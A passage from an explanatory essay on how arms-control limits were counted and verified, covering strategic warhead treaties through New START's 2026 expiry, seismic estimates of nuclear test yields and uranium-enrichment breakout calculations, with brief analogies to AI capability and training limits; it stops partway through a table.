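The limits were close to what each side already had or planned. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 delivery vehicles and would have to retire roughly a hundred, while the United States was already below 2,400. American programmes at the time came to 550 Minuteman IIIs, 496 Poseidons and 240 of the new Trident missiles. The total of 1,286 was just under the ceiling for missiles with MIRVs. Jackson got the equal limits he had wanted but complained that they were far too high.

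SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, set lower limits on some weapons within its overall limit. The overall limit of 2,400 was to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within it, the limit of 1,320 now covered bombers with long-range cruise missiles as well as missiles with MIRVs. At most 1,200 could be missiles with MIRVs, and at most 820 of those could be land-based missiles, which were the most accurate and the most exposed to attack. A new type of land-based missile could carry no more than ten warheads.

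Negotiators had no way to look inside a missile, so they wrote a counting rule based on flight tests, which radar and satellites could observe. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. At two Soviet bases, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like the silos for six-warhead missiles, and Moscow agreed to count all the silos there as holding MIRVed missiles. Negotiators deliberately chose a rule that overcounted because an undercount would have been impossible to detect.

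Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the treaty never took legal effect. Both governments said they would respect it anyway. The United States did so until November 1986, when it fitted one more B-52 bomber with cruise missiles and exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,320.

### From launchers to warheads

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) made the warhead the main unit. Each side could have 6,000 warheads on 1,600 delivery vehicles. The treaty attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so neither side had to count them one by one. The number was ten for the Soviet SS-18, eight for the Trident II and three for the Minuteman III. Each deployed missile counted as carrying that number even if it carried fewer, and inspectors could check that it did not carry more. The 1972 freeze had not limited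 the number of warheads on a missile, but under START I each extra warhead used up part of the allowance.

Bombers counted as fewer warheads than they could carry. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles could carry twenty but counted as ten, and a Soviet one could carry up to sixteen but counted as eight. A bomber armed only with bombs and short-range missiles counted as one. The usual justification was that bombers take hours to reach their targets and can turn back, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. A second treaty, START II, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. The two presidents signed it in 1993, but it never entered into force.

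The Moscow Treaty of 2002, by contrast, did not define a warhead or include any counting rule. In fewer than 500 words, George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed that neither country would have more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads on 31 December 2012. The limit applied only on that date, the last day of the treaty's term. Although the limit was written as a range, any number up to 2,200 complied. The range came from a public statement by Bush in 2001 about how many warheads the United States would need. The United States counted the warheads actually on its missiles and the weapons stored at its bomber bases. Russia had wanted rules like those of START I.

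START I and the Moscow Treaty applied to the same forces for several years. In 2009 the United States had about 5,900 warheads under START I and about 2,100 by its own count under the Moscow Treaty. Much of the difference came from missiles that carried fewer warheads than the number attributed to them under START I, and from launchers that still counted under that treaty although they no longer held nuclear missiles.

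None of these treaties obliged either country to dismantle a warhead. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits arms-control treaties with allowing the huge fall in both countries' stockpiles since the Cold War. "Allowing" is about right, because the end of the Cold War mattered at least as much, and thousands of the weapons removed were short-range ones that no strategic treaty counted.

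### Twenty bombers under New START

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, set three main ceilings to be met by February 2018. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, each side could have 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The limit of 800 was meant to slow a breakout. Without it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, a country could have kept spare launchers and expanded its deployed forces quickly.

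The Pentagon's 2014 force plan exactly met two of the ceilings. It had 400 land-based missiles, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers deployed, for a total of 700, and 454 silos, 280 submarine tubes and 66 bombers in all, for a total of 800. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, fourteen submarines with twenty usable tubes each make 280 launchers, but no more than 240 are deployed because two boats are in overhaul at any time.

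For missiles, the treaty counted the warheads actually loaded instead of attributing a fixed number to each missile type. An inspector picked a missile, the host removed its nose cone and covered the warheads, and the inspector counted the covered shapes. This method was more exact than START I's, but it left out spare capacity. A missile built for eight warheads but carrying four counted as four, and the other four could be kept in storage, ready to be reloaded.

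For bombers, the treaty used a simple fiction. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an honest count of loaded weapons would have been zero, and a count of stored weapons would have meant inspecting the bunkers. Each deployed bomber therefore counted as one warhead. Take twenty American B-52s, each able to carry twenty nuclear cruise missiles, with all 400 missiles stored at their bases. Their effect on the count depends entirely on the agreement:

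| Agreement | Main unit | Limit for each side | What the twenty bombers count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | 1,710 (US), 2,358 (Soviet Union) | 0 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Delivery vehicles | 2,400, then 2,250 | 20 delivery vehicles |
| START I, 1991 | Attributed warheads | 6,000 | 200 warheads |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Warheads, undefined | 1,700 to 2,200 | 400 warheads, on the American reading |
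| New START, 2010 | Warheads on missiles, plus one per bomber | 1,550 | 20 warheads |

If the same 400 weapons had been warheads on missiles, they would have taken up more than a quarter of New START's limit of 1,550. In 2010 the White House advertised that limit as 74 per cent below START I's and 30 per cent below the Moscow Treaty's. These percentages were arithmetically correct, but the three treaties counted different things.

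The last data the United States published, for March 2023, listed 1,419 warheads on 662 delivery vehicles under the treaty's counting rule. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2026) counts about 1,670 deployed strategic warheads, because it includes some 300 weapons stored at American bomber bases. The paper describes its count as more realistic, which is true for estimating how many weapons could be used within days. The treaty's rule suited verification, because inspectors could apply it without entering a bunker.

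### The dispute over sealed tubes

To get down to 800 launchers, the United States converted some instead of destroying them. The Navy closed four of the 24 tubes on each of its fourteen missile submarines, which removed 56 launchers from the count. The Air Force removed the nuclear equipment from part of the B-52 fleet. According to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, 30 of the Air Force's 76 B-52s can use only conventional weapons.

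From 2018 Russia objected that it could not confirm the conversions. Its foreign ministry listed the 56 tubes, 41 B-52s (including some in storage) and four silos that Washington had reclassified as training silos. It argued that all 101 should still count, which would have put the United States at about 900 launchers. Russia disputed whether a submarine tube with its cover bolted down had stopped being a launcher, but it never challenged the limit of 800.

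American officials answered that the conversions followed the treaty's procedures. They read the treaty as requiring that a tube or bomber become incapable of its nuclear task, but not that the change be permanent. They may well be right about the law, but Russia's worry was still reasonable. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis says that the tube conversions looked fairly reversible to him when he last studied them, and that nobody had poured concrete into the tubes. The ceiling on launchers was meant to prevent a quick expansion, and scrapping a launcher does more to prevent that than a conversion a shipyard can reverse.

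A more serious failure began in August 2022, when Russia stopped American inspections of its bases. It said that Western sanctions and travel bans imposed over the war in Ukraine kept its own inspectors out of the United States. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to keep to its numerical limits. Satellite images could still be used to count silos and submarines, but not warheads. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. In January 2025 the State Department said it could no longer determine whether Russia was complying. It had high confidence that there had been no large-scale breach in 2024, but thought that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit at times.

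Independent analysts also cannot determine whether Russia has stayed within the limits. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. The total of 1,596 exceeds the limit of 1,550 by 46 before counting any bombers, yet they judge that Russia appears to have stayed within the limits. The excess is presumably smaller than the error in the estimate.

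### After 5 February 2026

New START allowed one extension of five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, so it had to end on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called this a good idea. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington had still given no formal answer on the day before the treaty expired. The United States refused the offer in public statements. Kimball (2026) records in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said on 4 February that real arms control was impossible without China. The next day Trump called for a new and modernised treaty.

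The fullest account of the American reasons is a speech by Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, printed as DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. Very little of it concerns whether 1,550 was too high or too low for two countries. He objected to what the number left out:

- China was not a party. It had a relatively small arsenal in 2010 and, on his account, will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.
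- Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons did not count. Gebara (2026), a US Air Force general, put them at about 2,000 in testimony to Congress.
- Neither did two new Russian weapons, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, which are neither ballistic missiles nor bombers.

DiNanno added that New START had covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile. This comparison is lopsided because it counts stored weapons only on the Russian side. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve, which the treaty did not count either. DiNanno's complaint about shorter-range weapons is stronger, because Russia has many more of them than the United States, and successive American governments had tried and failed to bring them into a treaty.

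China's ambassador replied that his country would not join disarmament talks at this stage and that the two largest powers should cut first. TASS cites figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that put China's stockpile at 600 warheads in January 2025, against 4,309 for Russia and 3,700 for the United States. No number seems likely to suit all three. An equal ceiling near 1,550 would give China room to grow, while a lower one for China alone would be the kind of ratio limit that Japan came to resent. Russia says that a new treaty would also have to take account of British and French weapons.

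Another dispute was whether the numbers were worth keeping without the rest of the treaty. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends the refusal, arguing that Putin offered no verification and that Russia had been violating the treaty for years. Lewis, who is no admirer of the administration, similarly argues that without agreed definitions or inspections, each country could have decided for itself what counts as a deployed weapon. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, thought an informal limit was still useful. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, she told a Senate committee that the country should not have to face a Chinese build-up and a rapid Russian one at the same time. Her argument holds even without perfect verification if Russia would add warheads more slowly under a political promise than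 without one, which seems likely but is hard to show.

Neither Russia nor the United States has confirmed any increase in its deployed strategic forces since February. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Axios reported a six-month understanding between the two governments, and the Kremlin confirmed that negotiators had discussed one. American officials later denied that any such agreement existed.

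One report, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026), stated on 10 February that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines, which would presumably have required it to start reopening the sealed tubes. Later accounts do not support this. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026), written in late September for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, found no sign that either side had deployed extra warheads or launchers. In October, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), by a serving naval officer who wants more launchers at sea, still gave the number of working tubes as twenty per submarine. The absence of signs is better evidence about launchers than about warheads, because outsiders could not see whether a submarine had left port with more warheads on the same missiles.

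Everything else published about larger forces concerns what the two countries could do. The US Air Force says it is prepared to put more warheads on its Minuteman missiles and make every B-52 nuclear-capable again, if ordered. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the land-based missiles could go from 400 warheads to 800, though this would be expensive and take a lot of labour, and that the submarines could carry another 800 to 900. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed force by up to 60 per cent. Arming bombers would take hours or days, but loading the submarines would take months and loading the land-based missiles several years. The rapid Russian build-up that Gottemoeller described and the American increases that DiNanno said the president could order are therefore still forecasts.

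In July Russia's envoy in Geneva told Sputnik that Washington had let the treaty lapse because it wanted to use its spare capacity (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it and announced no talks on limits. The year for which Putin offered to observe the old limits ends in February 2027, and he has said that Russia will then consider whether to continue.

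## Measurement error and the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

New START's inspectors could count covered warheads one at a time, but a foreign government usually has to estimate the yield, or explosive force, of an underground nuclear test from ground vibrations recorded thousands of kilometres away. For much of the Cold War, such an estimate could be half the true yield or twice it. Comparing these estimates with an exact treaty limit leads to two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a lawful test whose estimated yield is above the limit, and a missed breach is an unlawful test whose estimated yield is below it. A government can avoid most false alarms by protesting only when the estimate is far above the limit, but it will then miss more breaches.

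### The magnitude 4.75 proposal

In 1958 scientists from both Cold War blocs agreed in Geneva that a network of 160 to 170 control posts could identify most underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more. A kiloton is the energy of about 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons. American tests in Nevada that October suggested that the network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. The Soviet delegation refused to consider the new data, and talks on a complete ban stalled.

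On 11 February 1960, the United States proposed to ban only the nuclear tests it thought it could monitor. Eisenhower (1960), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters that the threshold for underground tests was still open to negotiation. His delegation in Geneva proposed a threshold of seismic magnitude 4.75. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the waves a seismometer records, so each extra unit means waves ten times as large.

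A draft instruction to the delegation, in the State Department's *Tabs A and B to Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva* (1960), explains that setting the limit in terms of magnitude would bypass the two sides' disagreement over how many kilotons a given magnitude represented. Seismometers would measure magnitude directly. Secretary of State Christian Herter told his British counterpart in the State Department's *Telegram 5562 to London* (1960) that joint research would progressively lower the threshold.

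Under the draft, inspectors would visit 20 per cent of the events above magnitude 4.75 that the network could not identify, or 10 to 20 events a year in the Soviet Union. The Pentagon wanted them to visit every unidentified event above magnitude 5. Keeny, a White House science official, answered in *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny* that deterrence did not require catching every violation, because only a series of secret tests would be a real threat.

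In March the Soviet Union accepted the 4.75 threshold, provided that both sides also stopped testing below it for a time. The leaders were to meet in Paris to settle the length of that pause and the number of inspections, but the summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May.

A limit at magnitude 4.75 would have been about four times stricter for the Soviet Union than for the United States. American officials thought that magnitude corresponded to about 19 or 20 kilotons. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, it turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main test site the Soviet Union later developed, in Kazakhstan.

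### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists convert magnitude (m) to yield (Y, in kilotons) with a formula of the form m = a + b log Y. They find the constants a and b from explosions of known yield, and the constants differ from one test site to another. Richards and Zavales give these published values:

- Nevada, in wet volcanic rock: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Balapan, part of the Soviet site in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

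A 150-kiloton explosion registers magnitude 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 at Balapan. An analyst who put the Balapan reading into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons, more than three times the true yield.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, attributes the difference to geology. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, and transmits them well. American analysts had derived their formula from American and French tests because they knew those yields. Without a correction, usually called the bias, they measured Soviet tests as if they had taken place in Nevada.

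### How 150 kilotons was chosen

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, forbidding underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. The delegations had written the text in about three weeks, with a blank for the yield limit.

Timerbaev (2007), one of the Soviet negotiators, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that his country's weapons agencies had wanted a sliding scale, with one or two tests a year above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four at 500 kilotons, and so on down. The Americans would not discuss numbers at that stage, and such a scale would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would allow. Ten years later, William Hyland, a former aide to Henry Kissinger, told him that the American military had asked for 600 kilotons, but Kissinger thought this too high and settled on 200 with Andrei Gromyko, the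 Soviet foreign minister. According to Hyland, Nixon asked for 150 instead at the summit, and Brezhnev agreed, while Gromyko objected that the Americans had already accepted 200. Timerbaev was not in the room but considers the story fairly reliable. If it is right, the 150-kiloton limit came from bargaining rather than from a study of weapons or seismometers.

The political reasons for a high number are clearer. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* describes a president weakened by Watergate, a summit already scheduled and no other arms treaty ready to sign. A high threshold avoided the argument over inspections and let the weapons laboratories continue most of their work. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon accepted a ceiling because the Pentagon opposed a complete ban while Moscow kept pressing for one.

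Critics who wanted a full ban called the limit meaningless. Timerbaev reports that in the five years before the treaty, the United States had carried out only seven tests above 150 kilotons, and the Soviet Union eighteen. The limit was also higher than detection required. A 1973 speech in the Congressional Record cited expert testimony that seismologists could already tell explosions from earthquakes down to a few kilotons. In the Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the Ford administration defended the limit on the grounds that neither country could now test weapons of a megaton or more. This was a real restriction, but both countries had already largely finished developing their most powerful warheads.

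Weapon designers wanted to test as close to the limit as possible but could not predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that "one or two slight unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation. This allowed for the tester's error in predicting a yield but not for the other country's error in measuring it. In 1976 a second treaty applied the 150-kiloton limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, because nobody could rule out that such an explosion was also a weapon test.

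### A test of exactly 150 kilotons

In the 1980s, American officials usually described their estimates of Soviet yields as accurate to within a factor of two. The Office of Technology Assessment defined this to mean that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100.

Suppose that a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons. About 95 per cent of readings will fall between 75 and 300, and half will be above 150. A verifier who protested at any reading over the limit would accuse an obedient country half the time. One who waited for a reading above 300 would seldom make that mistake, but would miss half of all tests that really were 300 kilotons. The table gives the chances for several true yields, if the errors follow the bell curve that seismologists normally assume for magnitudes:

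| True yield | One test reads above 150 | One test reads above 300 | At least one of ten tests reads above 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons | 13% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 200 kilotons | 79% | 13% | 74% |
| 300 kilotons | 97.5% | 50% | 99.9% |

A verifier who gets a single reading of 200 kilotons can conclude only that the yield was probably between 100 and 400, which does not establish a violation. But a country that tested ten times at 200 kilotons would probably produce at least one reading above 300, and it could not know in advance which test would reveal the violation. For this reason, the Office of Technology Assessment warns against treating the error range as room for cheating. The same reasoning applies to any limit on an uncertain score, including a score for an AI model's capabilities.

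All of this holds only for random error, which differs from test to test. A wrong bias correction shifts every reading in the same direction, and averaging more tests does not remove the shift. The 1980s dispute was mainly about this second kind of error.

### Accusations and replies

Neither country had ratified the treaty, though both promised in 1976 to observe it. In January 1984 Ronald Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the limit, and his administration repeated the charge in 1987. Moscow denied it. The evidence was seismic. The largest Soviet tests had risen from magnitude 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976.

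Whether a Soviet test with a seismic magnitude of 6.2 violated the limit depended on how much was subtracted from the magnitude before it was converted to a yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, use a Nevada formula for large explosions, log Y = 1.25m − 4.95, which gives about 630 kilotons for an uncorrected 6.2. In 1977 the American government began subtracting 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes, which lowers the estimate to about 355 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh argued for subtracting 0.45, which lowers it to about 173 kilotons.

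Evernden and Marsh had two independent reasons for the larger correction. Surface waves, which the hot rock under Nevada barely weakens, gave yields for Soviet tests that were one-quarter to one-third of the uncorrected figures. The travel times of the deeper waves, which slow down in hot rock, also supported a correction of 0.45. Even with this correction, the estimated yields of the five largest tests ranged from about 155 to 195 kilotons, with a mean of about 175. Evernden and Marsh acknowledged that these tests might have slightly exceeded the limit, or that small errors in the formula or the correction might explain the excess.

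The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could be estimated at above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. The office judged the Soviet pattern consistent with a country observing the 150-kiloton limit. There is strong evidence against regular tests of 300 kilotons or more. The office could not rule out a few tests at 160 or 170 kilotons, but those would have mattered little militarily and might have passed as slight, unintended breaches.

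The treaty required the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of two past tests in each testing area, but only after ratification. Seismologists could have used this information to calculate the bias in their yield estimates. The Senate withheld ratification partly because it doubted those estimates, so the data that would have improved them was never exchanged. Even with the data, many experts would have wanted independent proof that the declared yields were true.

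The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable down a hole beside the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. The speed of the crushing gives the yield. The administration claimed the system was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismic measurements could be about as accurate if the two governments first used CORRTEX on a few tests to calibrate the Soviet site, which would avoid a permanent foreign presence there.

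In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one nuclear explosion at its test site, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both were planned to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. The governments did not publish the exact yields at the time, but if both fell within that range, the results confirmed the bias that seismologists had estimated from a distance. Random scatter in the yield estimates remained, and the United States still insisted on stronger verification.

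New protocols, agreed in June 1990, provided for closer monitoring of tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with making ratification possible. The treaty took effect on 11 December, but the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so no Soviet test took place under the new rules.

### The line at zero

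The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". During the negotiations the nuclear powers had sought exceptions for very small tests, but their preferred limits ranged from a few pounds of TNT equivalent for the United States to a few hundred tons for France. In August 1995 Bill Clinton backed a ban on tests of any size, which meant the nuclear powers did not have to agree on a threshold.

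A complete test ban is simple to state, but no instrument can confirm that a country is complying with it. According to papers published by the State Department, advisers to the American government predicted in 1960 that some explosions would always be too small to distinguish from earthquakes, so accepting a ban would be a political decision. Testing in a large underground cavity, known as decoupling, makes detection harder because the air space muffles the shock before it reaches the rock. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that decoupling could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 70.

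Like earlier drafts, the treaty also does not define "explosion". The United States takes the word to cover any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes on average at least one more to split. Subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out, remain legal. On this reading, legality depends on what happens inside the device, and an experiment just over the limit might release less energy than a few pounds of explosive. Some American critics have claimed that Russia reads the treaty more loosely. Before ratification in 2000, the Russian government told its parliament that the treaty did ban experiments with self-sustaining reactions. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

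In 2019 the American Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not observing the zero standard. In autumn 2025 Donald Trump said Russia and China were secretly testing underground and ordered American tests "on an equal basis". Both countries denied the accusation. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno made a more specific charge in the Geneva speech in which he also criticised New START. He accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons, and using decoupling to hide them. China called the charge false. Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nor, the Chinese test site. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring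 network confirmed two very small events, twelve seconds apart. It said that they were far below the roughly 500 tons that its network can reliably detect, and that it could not determine their cause from the data.

Under the Balapan formula, magnitude 2.75 would correspond to an explosion of about 5 tons in solid rock, or about 1,500 tons in a cavity that reduced the signal by a factor of 70. Nobody has calibrated the formula for Lop Nor or for explosions this small, and the event may not have been an explosion at all. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve such cases, but only after it enters into force, which requires ratification by both the United States and China.

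## Limits set to give warning time in uranium enrichment

A seismometer can detect a nuclear test only after a country has built a device to test. Limits on uranium enrichment apply earlier. Negotiators decide how much warning they want before a country could obtain enough material for one bomb, then work out how much equipment and uranium would leave that much time. Breakout time originally meant how long a country would need to obtain enough material for a bomb, starting from the equipment and uranium it was allowed. People proposing caps on AI training have since borrowed the term.

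Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in fast-rotating cylinders called centrifuges, which push the heavier molecules towards the wall. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a ban on equipment that can enrich uranium for bombs would also ban equipment for making reactor fuel.

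### A bomb's worth of material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. It plans inspections using a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists this as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before use in a weapon, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

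A country may own many times these amounts. The numbers affect how often inspectors come, together with an estimate of how fast a country could turn each material into finished metal bomb parts if everything else were ready. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, sets out the detection goals that go with these estimates:

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
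|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds or mixtures | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

A group of technical advisers proposed the quantities and detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines. The quantities are still in use.

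Cochran, a physicist who worked for an American environmental group, thinks the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. His group estimates that a country with little technical skill needs 16 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium for a 20-kiloton bomb, and a highly skilled one needs 5. He also objects to the one-month goal because it is longer than the nine days or less that Los Alamos took to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb, yet too short for diplomats to respond to an alarm.

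Measurement error is a problem here too, as it was with the 150-kiloton limit. In a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, the recorded and measured amounts of plutonium typically differ by 0.5 to 1 per cent of the amount processed. Cochran calculates that for a small plant handling 80 tonnes of fuel a year, this difference is between half and one significant quantity. An operator could hide a theft of that size within the normal discrepancy.

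The US Department of Energy uses a threshold of 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the International Atomic Energy Agency's 8 kilograms, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, explains that the agency has not adopted the lower figure because inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and it is chronically short of money. The agency's figure therefore probably depends as much on what member governments will pay for as on the physics of bombs.

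### The line at 20 per cent

Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace this cut-off to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. The United States wanted to export fuel for research reactors without giving any country enough for a bomb of even one kiloton. Hafstad estimated that such a bomb would need at least 2/C^1.7 kilograms of uranium, where C is the fraction of uranium-235. That gives about 31 kilograms at 20 per cent and 2 kilograms for fully enriched uranium.

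Hafstad considered uranium enriched up to 10 per cent safe in any quantity. Reactors ran better on 20 per cent, so he allowed that level too, provided that no country held more than his formula permitted. A single research reactor of a popular American type contained 20 to 30 kilograms, and customers soon needed more than the formula allowed. In 1958 the United States began exporting weapon-grade fuel instead, and had exported almost 18 tonnes by 1978. It later returned to the 20 per cent limit, but nobody revived the limit on quantity that was supposed to make that level safe.

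The agency counts uranium very differently on either side of the cut-off. It treats 125 kilograms enriched to 20 per cent as one significant quantity, which inspectors aim to check monthly, but treats the same amount at 19.9 per cent as a third of one, which they aim to check yearly. Cochran notes that 375 kilograms just below the cut-off officially count as one significant quantity, but after further enrichment would yield about three bombs' worth by the agency's measure.

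The 20 per cent limit now matters commercially because several new reactor designs need fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argue in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20 per cent. The American Nuclear Society, the professional body for American nuclear engineers, defended the existing limit in its *Open letter to Science*. In January 2025, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons was planning to ask the National Academies to study the risks, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

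### Where the work goes

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). A plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns out a mass P of product and a mass T of leftover uranium, called tails. If f, p and t are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, the work is

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)).

Producing one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, which is 27.8 kilograms, takes about 5,360 separative work units (SWU) if the feed is natural uranium at 0.711 per cent uranium-235 and the tails are at 0.3 per cent. Because the masses must balance, the feed mass is F = P(p − t)/(f − t) and the tails mass is T = F − P, where P is the product mass and p, t and f are the uranium-235 fractions of the product, tails and feed. F is then about 6,060 kilograms and T about 6,035. The separative work is PV(p) + TV(t) − FV(f), where the value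 function V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed.

The same formula shows how much of that work a country has done at each stage on the way, if it keeps the tails at 0.3 per cent throughout:

| Enrichment | Uranium remaining | Uranium-238 atoms per atom of uranium-235 | Work done so far | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 140 | 0 SWU | 0% |
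| 3.67% | 739 kg | 26 | 3,440 SWU | 64% |
| 20% | 126 kg | 4 | 4,850 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 0.7 | 5,230 SWU | 98% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 0.1 | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

Enriching uranium means removing uranium-238, and most of it is removed in the first step. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. By 3.67 per cent enrichment, a level suitable for power reactors, a country has removed 114 of those 140 and done nearly two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. In practice, an operator in a hurry would leave more uranium-235 in the waste at the later stages, which saves work but uses more uranium.

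### A target of one year

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For ten years it could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, the IR-1. For fifteen years it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent or keep more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas (202.8 kilograms of uranium). American officials said that these limits together would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

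A rough calculation shows where the year comes from. An IR-1 does about 0.9 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550. The permitted stockpile already embodies about 940 of the 5,360 SWU that a significant quantity requires. The remaining 4,420 would take a little under twelve months. Other combinations give very different results:

| IR-1 centrifuges | Stockpile of gas at 3.67% | Breakout time |
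|---|---|---|
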